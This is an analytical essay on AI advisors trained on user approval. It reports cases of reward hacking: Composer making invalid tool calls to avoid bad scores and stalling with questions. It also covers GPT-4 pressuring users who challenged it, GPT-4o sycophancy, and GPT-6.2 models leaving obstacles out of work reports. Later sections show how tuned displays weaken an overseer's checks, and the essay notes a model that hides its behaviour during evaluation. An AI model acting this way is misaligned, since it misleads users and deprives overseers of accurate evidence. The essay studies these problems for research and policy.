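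The method also needs fresh responses to the current version of the model. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step. The rule behind the model's suggestions may therefore change several times in a working day, which gives users little chance to learn it.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of standard tests and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the method made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Whether an edit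 stays in the code is a better measure of quality than a keypress, because users tend to remove code that soon fails.

In March 2026, Cursor described two ways Composer had learned to get around this reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the bad score.

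Suppose a success earns 1, a failure loses 1, and the agent succeeds with probability *s*. An attempt earns 2*s* − 1 on average, which is negative when *s* is below one half. A broken call in effect earns 0 because the example is discarded, so it is the better choice when the agent is more likely to fail than succeed. Tab's reward also gave 0 for doing nothing, but Tab's designers wanted the model to stay silent when unsure. Composer had the same option by accident, and Cursor removed it by counting broken calls as failures.

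The second fault was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions can be useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

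Like the AI that waits in the off-switch game, Composer let the user decide, but it had learned to ask questions because asking kept its score from falling. An overseer who counted how often the agent asked before acting would have thought it was becoming more careful.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of cheating is a greater risk with live users than in a simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores users' responses. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with, because cheating in a simulation simply earns a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, which in effect gives the company a bug report for each attempt.

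This argument is fair for failures that users can see. Someone who asked for an edit and got a fourth question instead will notice. But the reward already came from users' responses, and it kept favouring the questions. Staff caught the problem by separately monitoring the rate of edits. The argument is weaker still for faults that users miss, because satisfied users don't report bugs. Wen and colleagues' evaluators often approved wrong programs that passed their few tests.

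Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer in future, with users judging finished results less often but more clearly. That would bring the reward closer to a team objective if users can tell whether the result is good. But users would also see less of how the agent produced it, and Lang and colleagues found that training can favour hidden errors under that condition.

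### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Cursor's account comes from the people who set the reward. Outside researchers usually see only what a model says to its users, so it is much harder for them to trace a behaviour to an incentive. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes an outside study by Kellogg, Randazzo and colleagues. They recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The record contains 4,339 prompts, many of which asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

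GPT-4 often responded to a challenge by arguing harder, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". At first it added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. When the consultants persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be more careful, but kept the conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and its rapport with them. It could tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" without changing its recommendation.

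This result is worrying for a decider who questions an advisor to check its advice, because answers that should help the decider find a mistake may instead make the advice more convincing. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes the result to how systems like GPT-4 are built, describing them as "designed for adoption and stickiness".

The study can't establish that cause. Nobody compared GPT-4 with a version that had not learned from human ratings, or randomly assigned consultants to challenge its answers. Someone who asks for a justification will naturally get one, with figures if the question is about a business. The consultants who kept asking may also have been those who received the weakest answers, or those who were harder to persuade. Either would produce longer and more varied defences later in the conversation, whatever GPT-4's training had rewarded.

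Approval training doesn't clearly predict this behaviour either. The more familiar worry is that a sycophantic model will give way when a user objects. Approval training might reward a firm defence with some users and giving way with others, but if it can explain both outcomes, neither is strong evidence that it is the cause. A better test would give the same challenges to one model before and after approval training. Half the challenges should be mistaken, to show whether the model holds firm more often when it is right.

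Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, questions whether the business problem has a correct answer and says a student might reasonably defend a choice against an expert too. He also points out that the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Accounts of the study also report different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Walsh's 72 are those who tried to check GPT-4's output, so the larger figure may include people who never questioned it.

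### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for users who, unlike the consultants, did not try to check what they were told. They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each of these problems. They looked separately for signs that any of them had occurred, such as regret.

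To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. It also wrote descriptions of the behaviour, which the researchers grouped and summarised without exposing individual users.

| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
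|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes moderate cases as well as severe ones. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. That is rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

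The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A programmer can run the code to check the AI's answer, while someone who asks whether a partner is a narcissist has no such test and may be asking because they don't trust their own judgement.

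In some conversations, users had the AI write all their messages to a romantic interest and tell them when to send each one, and they came back for the next message after each reply. Some later told the AI that they regretted sending its words, saying things like "it wasn't me". Other users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed no regret, which suggests that they had not recognised that their beliefs were distorted.

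The AI rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often, it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, or gave confident answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person secretly felt. Users usually asked for these responses and often built on them. In the courtroom experiment, by contrast, a prosecutor fabricated evidence to change a resistant juror's mind. An advisor does not need to do this to win acceptance from a willing user.

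The AI ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could rate a case severe when a person would rate it moderate. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues therefore offer their figures as a broad picture. The figures in the last column of the table are probably too low, because users who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

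Deference is not in itself a harm on this definition either. Patients reasonably defer to doctors, and someone who relies on satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing control of where to go. But as signs of dependence on the AI increased from none to severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose, as did the share of those in which disempowerment seemed to have happened. At the extreme, users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first.

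### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, as did those with the same potential to distort value judgements or actions. The share was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had apparently acted against their own values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases.

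Oberman's model of cultivation assumes that people who already defer to an advisor rate its answers more highly. These ratings support that assumption but don't confirm it, because they compare conversations by different people, while the model concerns one person whose reliance grows. The low ratings from users with regrets also suggest that any higher ratings from deference can disappear once the user notices the damage.

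The people who get validation from an AI may be more generous raters. Suppose that 100 users are eager for validation and give a thumbs-up 80% of the time whatever the AI says, while 900 others do so 60% of the time. The AI validates doubtful beliefs for 50 users in the first group and 90 in the second. Its validating conversations then have an approval rate of 67%, compared with 62% overall, even though validation didn't make any user more likely to give a thumbs-up. The pattern that Sharma and colleagues found held across all topics of conversation, so differences between topics can't explain it, though differences between people who discuss the same topic still could.

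The researchers tested the incentive more directly with a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It scored 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts, which the researchers had chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering replies. In some, for example, a user asked the AI to make a personal decision. The researchers then kept the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. Larger groups made the selection stricter, so if the preference model favoured disempowering replies, these should have become more common as the groups grew.

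Their frequency hardly changed. Training an advisor with this preference model would therefore give it little incentive either to encourage deference on these prompts or to avoid it. Raw thumbs-up ratings might create a stronger incentive to encourage deference than a reward that also covers honesty and harm. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also a fairly mild form of selection, and reinforcement learning can discover replies that the original model would almost never give.

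In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and it also appeared within the riskiest subjects. An advisor that cultivated reliance would produce such a trend, but so would users growing more comfortable confiding in an AI, or a change in who left ratings. For instance, as models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes would have declined and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

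### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI has described both the reward and the behaviour that followed in one well-known case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

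OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a partial explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

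A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings could make training favor flattery, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.4 higher on users' ratings. If ratings have a weight of 10% and the main reward has the rest, flattery changes the total by −0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.05, so training discourages it. If ratings have a weight of 30%, the change is −0.07 + 0.12 = +0.05, so training encourages it.

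Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other test results also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Choosing a version by users' ratings resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

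This case is the strongest evidence from deployed chatbots that an approval objective can make an advisor worse, and it agrees with the laboratory results on training for approval. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and introduced fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. To find out how much of the flattery came from the additional reward, the company would have needed to train the update again without that reward and change nothing else.

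### Work reports that leave out obstacles

Flattery is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but an omission from an otherwise accurate report is much harder to spot. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which carry out long professional tasks and then tell the user what they did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the two models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

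The increase appeared in two tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that the company added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models could usually report the obstacle and had not simply failed to notice it.

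A user who receives finished work has to decide whether to accept it, and may rely mainly on the model's own report. Suppose a model has to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files and one is missing. A report that gives the total for eleven months without mentioning the gap looks complete, and the user will probably accept it. Training can favour this kind of omission, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message.

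That similarity doesn't show that the same incentive caused the omissions, and OpenAI has not traced them to a reward for approval. The company also says that both models achieve better results with fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Pressure to be brief could cut warnings along with everything else, even if no user preferred the shorter report. The cause matters because if it were approval, the developer would have to stop rewarding reports that hide problems, whereas a fault due to brevity might need only a rule about what a short report must include.

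### Finding the incentive in the records

To show that an incentive to leave out warnings is present, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, a company would have to find that leaving them out earns more reward. It can't learn this from ordinary usage records, because replies with and without warnings go to different people with different problems. It would have to include or omit the warning at random among similar users with similar requests.

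Companies that train on live responses may already have some of this information. Cursor's method lets the model vary its behaviour randomly and then reinforces whatever received a high reward, so two programmers in nearly the same situation will sometimes see different suggestions. With hundreds of millions of requests a day, Cursor could check whether programmers accept shorter code more often and, by following that code for some months, whether it contains more faults. An outsider could not check either of these from a collection of transcripts.

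To show that a model pursues an incentive, someone has to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Among the deployed systems, Composer provides the closest thing to such a test. It asked more and more questions under one reward, and Cursor stabilised the behaviour by changing that reward. A published comparison with an otherwise identical model under the old reward would be stronger evidence, but Cursor had little reason to keep a faulty agent in service for an experiment.

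Cultivation would be even harder to detect, because it takes place over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. A user who asked for an opinion in January and for instructions in June would appear in such data as two unrelated people. A company could link the two conversations through the user's account and see whether reliance had grown, though this would reduce the user's privacy. It would also need to give a randomly chosen group of users a different version of the advisor to tell whether the advisor had encouraged that growth or users had simply found its advice good.

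## Where improving joint decisions becomes manipulation of the overseer

Suppose a company ran such an experiment and found that users accept more advice when the advice leaves out a warning. The company would know that it can influence users, but not whether doing so wrongs them. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants did better at dating paintings when the display overstated the advisor's confidence. Whether to call that display a helpful design or a deception depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which is disputed.

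### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion openly removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases, people know why they acted as they did, whereas manipulated people don't fully know, because someone secretly interfered with how they decided.

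This definition explains how a true message can be manipulative. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt stressed, anxious or like failures. Facebook said the report was misleading and that the tools were not for targeting advertisements. An advertisement shown at such a moment could be entirely accurate, but the teenager wouldn't know why it had appeared then. Susser and colleagues consider this the clearest of the three real cases they examine.

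Susser and colleagues also invent a harder case. You love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking them, although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the decision was better by your own standards. If other friends had kept putting martinis in front of you until you gave in, that would not have been manipulation, because you would have seen what they were doing. Anyone who cares mainly about results will think these verdicts should be reversed.

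Critics also doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and still gives in was either coerced by irresistible pressure or acted on a bad reason.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how much an influencer would have to reveal, such as whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because people can work out roughly why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers, since that would undermine an assumption people normally rely on. By this standard, an advisor's builder need not publish the formula behind a confidence display. But users reasonably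 assume that advice labelled 80% confident is right about 80% of the time, and an inflated display makes that assumption false.

Susser and colleagues' definition also fits trained advisors less well because it requires someone to have hidden the influence intentionally. When a misleading display emerges from training, there may be no such person.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

With this problem in mind, Carroll and colleagues described manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. By their definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test they suggest, based on work by Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would adapt if its actions affected people differently.

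Li and Yin's procedure for altering explanations meets this description, because it searches for the explanation that a model of the person predicts will work. A finished formula for inflating confidence doesn't meet it, because the formula never changes, but the process that chose the formula does, because different data about people would have produced a different formula. Examining only the finished advisor could therefore miss planning that took place during training.

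The four criteria work best when they all agree, as they do for the chatbot that learned to tell users a failed flight booking had gone through. Better ratings gave it an incentive, it made the claim too often for this to be an accident, users couldn't see that the booking had failed, and a traveller left without a ticket was clearly harmed.

Software that chooses the order of maths exercises is a harder case. It has an incentive to change what students believe, it plans how to do so, and students may not know how it picks the exercises. Carroll and colleagues point out that the software would be useless if it did none of this. Without a criterion of harm, we would have to count good teaching software as manipulative.

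Harm is difficult to define, however. One approach compares how people develop with the system to how they would have developed without it. But people's views change anyway, sometimes for the worse, and it is unclear what "without the system" means. For a news recommender, it could mean random posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all. Each baseline gives a different amount of harm, and choosing between them involves judging which changes in people are good.

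Covertness is easier to agree on. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire in some cases.

### Whether the person would endorse the influence

Another test is whether people would approve of the influence if they knew about it. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Susser and colleagues quote, describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people "would critically endorse" if they considered them clearly and without error. Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical way to apply this test to social media, which is to ask users beforehand how much time they want to spend on a platform and afterwards whether they approve of how it changed them.

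The maths software easily passes this test, because a student who asks for help with maths wants their beliefs to change. Nobody has to decide how the student would have developed otherwise. The friends who posted the articles about calories might pass too. Susser and colleagues expect the drinker to feel manipulated on finding out what the friends did, but some drinkers would surely be grateful.

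The test is much less reliable when the influence changes what people approve of. Bob, a hypothetical user whom an AI turns into a conspiracy theorist, would give opposite answers before and after the change, and the test provides no rule for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform has a conflict of interest if its users want to use it less.

### Four ways of changing what a person sees

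The table applies these tests to four practices from the theory and experiments. In all four, someone or something chooses the display by predicting how the person will respond, so the practices differ mainly in covertness, harm and endorsement.

| Practice | Hidden? | Harm | Would the person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding advice the person would probably dismiss | Yes, if the person takes silence for agreement | Some mistakes go uncorrected | Probably, if interruptions are costly |
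| Inflating confidence | Yes | More wrong decisions if the advisor is less accurate than the person | Possibly in a quiz, but less likely at work |
| Altering explanations | Yes | Depends on the decision the explanation is meant to produce | Unlikely, because the person wanted the real reasons |
| Hiding options to pass on information | Only if the person doesn't know the rule | A better choice, but perhaps a false belief about what is available | Probably, if they can see the full list |

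A useful test is whether the practice would still work if the person knew about it. The shortened list of compatible software would still work. So would staying silent, because a doctor who knows that the advisor sometimes does this still saves time and won't mistake silence for agreement. But a doctor who knows that a confidence figure is inflated can discount it, and explanations unrelated to the AI's prediction can steer people only while they believe them.

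Definitions also differ on whether manipulation requires a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective that is hidden from them. An advisor with a team objective has the same aim as the decider, a correct answer. If the decider knows this, even a heavily inflated display may not count as manipulation under that definition. It still counts under Susser and colleagues' definition, because the means are hidden.

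### Three positions on altered displays

One position is to judge advice by its joint outcomes and treat the displayed confidence as a design choice like any other. Vodrahalli and colleagues come close to this with what they call "human-calibrated AI". They argue that people often can't use confidence figures correctly, so an accurate figure may not be the most useful one to show. Suppose people act on a displayed 80% as if it meant 65%, and on a displayed 92% as if it meant 80%. If the advice is right 80% of the time, showing the false figure of 92% produces the right response. Mapmakers draw roads wider than they really are for a similar reason. If the decision is a diagnosis, refusing to adjust the display also harms the patients whose misdiagnoses the adjustment would have prevented.

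The adjustment is right only for the average reader. Someone who takes figures literally will believe the 92%. A doctor may also use the figure for something else, such as telling a patient how certain the diagnosis is or deciding whether to order a second test.

A second position is that the advisor should give calibrated confidence and candid reasons, even if people sometimes decide less accurately as a result. A calibrated figure remains useful for a new decider or a new purpose, while a tuned one depends on how an earlier group of people reacted. Susser and colleagues also give a moral reason. They hold that manipulation harms the person manipulated even when it is justified, as it can be to save a kidnapping victim. On this view, any benefit has to outweigh that harm, and a few extra correct answers may not be enough.

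Calibration alone does not make an advisor candid, since the referral advisor could give the same figure, accurate on average, for referrals it knew to be good and ones it knew to be bad. A rule requiring candour would have to forbid this too, without requiring the advisor to report everything it knows, which nobody would have time to read. The loss of accuracy often harms patients or customers, who may care more about the result than about the doctor's autonomy.

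On the remaining position, altered displays are acceptable if people know about them and can switch them off. Some people set their clock five minutes fast, and it still helps them leave on time even though they know it is wrong and could correct it. A doctor might likewise choose a display that exaggerates warnings about drug interactions. This would satisfy Carroll and colleagues' condition for persuasion, as long as the doctor's assent was meaningful.

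Meaningful consent requires more than a line in the terms of service. If a display works less well when people understand it, the company that tuned it has a reason to describe it vaguely. "We adjust this display to support your decisions" could describe either a larger font or a screen that shows 80% when the advisor's measured accuracy is 60%. A notice that the figures run 20 points above measured accuracy would let people know what they were agreeing to, though they might then ignore the figures.

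### When the decider is also the overseer

These arguments change when the decider is an overseer, whose rejections check the advisor's conduct. For example, an AI agent proposes changes to a hospital's ordering system, and an engineer approves or rejects each one. If the display misleads the engineer, some decisions get worse, as they would with an ordinary decider, but the hospital also loses evidence about whether it can trust the agent.

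This makes it harder to judge the display by joint outcomes. The hospital learns about harmful proposals largely from the engineer who rejects them. If a new display leads the engineer to reject fewer proposals, the agent's record improves even if the proposals are no better. Harm from an approved change may take months to appear, and staff may never trace it to the agent.

The engineer's consent also justifies less than the consent of someone who decides only for themselves, because the engineer can agree to see an exaggerated figure, but the patients who depend on the ordering system have not agreed to a weaker check. And if the display has already made the engineer more trusting, the engineer approves of it partly because of that added trust.

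Rejecting sound proposals does harm too, so an overseer should not be as suspicious as possible. A display that corrects excessive suspicion could benefit the same patients. An invented example compares the two effects.

### One hundred proposals

An advisor makes 100 proposals, 90 good and 10 harmful. The overseer sees them in either a candid display or one the builder has tuned to raise acceptance.

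| | Candid display | Tuned display |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 70 | 85 |
| Harmful proposals accepted | 2 | 7 |
| Good proposals rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful proposals rejected | 8 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 88 |

The tuned display produces ten more correct decisions, but whether it is better depends on how bad it is to accept a harmful proposal. Suppose accepting a good proposal gains 1, accepting a harmful one loses *c*, and rejecting either has no effect. The candid display is then worth 70 − 2*c* and the tuned one 85 − 7*c*, so the tuned display is better only if *c* is less than 3.

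For minor changes to a website, *c* may well be below 3, in which case a builder who insisted on the candid display would give up useful work for little protection. If *c* is instead 10, as it might be when a harmful change could interrupt patients' medication, the candid display is worth 50 and the tuned one 15.

The tuned display can still score higher on a team objective that undercounts the harm. Suppose the builder discovers only one in five harmful acceptances before comparing the results. Each harmful acceptance then counts as a loss of 2 on average instead of 10. The candid display scores 70 − 4 = 66 and the tuned one 85 − 14 = 71, so the tuned display appears to be 5 better when it is really 35 worse. Short trials can also be misleading. If each proposal has a 10% chance of being harmful, about one in eight trials of 20 proposals will contain no harmful ones. In such a trial, the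 tuned display will tend to look better however large *c* is.

The tuned display also makes the overseer's rejections less informative about the advisor. Someone reviewing them would find eight harmful proposals with the candid display, but only three with the tuned one. Each rejection is slightly stronger evidence of harm with the tuned display, because three of its eight rejected proposals are harmful, compared with eight of 28 for the candid display. But the tuned display leaves far more harmful proposals among those accepted. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another, combines these effects. With the candid display, the overseer's decision carries about 0.10 bits of information about whether a proposal is harmful, compared with about 0.04 bits with the tuned one.

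That loss matters most when the advisor changes. If a share *h* of proposals is harmful and the overseer accepts the same proportions of good and harmful ones as before, the tuned display is better only if

*c* < (1 − *h*)/(3*h*).

At *h* = 10%, the limit is 3. If an update to the advisor doubles *h* to 20%, the limit falls to 1.33, so a tuned display that was worth using at *c* = 2 no longer is. The overseer would stop 16 harmful proposals with the candid display, up from 8, but only 6 with the tuned one, up from 3. A hospital using the tuned display would therefore have less evidence of the change that made switching back worthwhile.

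Someone who judges by joint outcomes can reply, correctly in principle, that the objective should have fully counted rare harms and the value of what rejections reveal. With those terms included, it would often favour candour. But somebody has to estimate the terms, and the tuned display leaves fewer detected harms to base the estimate on. This is a practical reason to give an overseer candid information even if one would accept a tuned display for other deciders.

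### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation and oversight separately. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

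The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. The ban covers systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data, for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or by gaming human feedback. It also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, which Susser and colleagues would classify as coercion. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider took suitable precautions.

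Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks, and how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. People who don't know that the display they see is inflated lack that understanding. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives and how it works. Another law firm, Wiggin, lists transparency and the user's consent among the factors that determine whether a system persuades or manipulates. This is close to accepting altered displays if people know about them.

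The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophical tests. An inflated display in a painting quiz would be lawful, however well hidden, but one that misled an overseer might not be, because harm to "another person" also counts. The guidelines require only a plausible causal link, which a randomised comparison of the two displays might provide, even though nobody could tell which five of the seven harmful acceptances in the example were due to the tuned display.

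In one example from the guidelines, a system learns to recognise when it is under evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The guidelines treat this as a deceptive technique that may fall under the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as enforceable from 2 August 2025, the date by which member states had to designate authorities and adopt penalties. About a year after the ban took effect, *Red Lines* found that no authority had announced any action under it.

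### Automation bias in human oversight

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems and does not depend on proof of harm. The European Commission's text requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. An overseer who sees a stated confidence of 80% when the advice is right 60% of the time can hardly interpret the output correctly. However, the article doesn't explicitly require calibrated confidence. It also requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, which does not ensure that they resist it.

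These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that fall under EU safety law. The regulation attributes the burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and national procedures for assessing compliance. It also relaxes a related duty, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

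Even when Article 14 applies, an inspector may struggle to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. In the example of the 100 proposals, the overseer can reject any proposal under either display. An inspector who looked for a working override button and a written warning about automation bias would approve both displays. To find the difference, the inspector would have to count how many known harmful proposals the overseer let through under each display.

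## Changing what the advisor is rewarded for

Even if an inspector discovers that a display lets harmful proposals through, training will keep favouring such displays for as long as they earn more reward. To remove the incentive, a developer has to change the reward.

The advice and its display affect what the decider believes, the belief affects whether the decider accepts the advice, and acceptance affects the outcome. An approval objective rewards the advisor based on the decider's belief, an acceptance objective based on acceptance, and a team objective based on the outcome. All three rewards depend on the belief, so an advisor that can change the belief can change its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses this as a general test, under which an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from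 the agent's action, through that thing, to its reward.

To remove the incentive, a remedy must therefore stop the reward from depending on whether the decider believes the advisor. Wei and colleagues' penalty on forbidden tactics made some ways of exploiting that dependence less rewarding but left it in place. Wen and colleagues removed it in their comparison run by rewarding correct answers whether or not anyone believed them. But that method needs an answer key, and much advice has none, or has value only through what the decider does with it.

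### Computing the reward as if beliefs had not moved

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Under a path-specific objective, the developer calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

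In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. A path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

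If a developer calculates an advisor's reward as if the decider had accepted the same recommendations as before, the advisor gets no extra reward for an inflated display, but also none for honestly helping the decider tell good advice from bad. Treating all of the decider's beliefs as delicate therefore removes the incentive to inform along with the incentive to mislead, which is a problem because an advisor is supposed to change beliefs.

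A developer could treat only some beliefs as delicate, which requires deciding what the advisor may influence. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, they treated users' tastes as delicate but left the system free to build users' loyalty through good service. Over 100 runs, tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, while loyalty changed just as fast. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. If a developer likewise left an advisor free to influence how much users rely on it, the advisor would still have an incentive to cultivate reliance.

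Some drift is built into that simulation, so even random recommendations moved users' tastes. The method protects people only where untargeted influence does little harm, which is difficult to prove.

It also needs a causal diagram of the situation, some way to observe beliefs, and an estimate of what people would have believed after the default action. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't supply that estimate, so the developer needs a simulation or further assumptions. A poor simulation of the decider could reward the wrong advice, but it would still remove the incentive to influence the decider as long as the simulated beliefs did not depend on the advisor's action.

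### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

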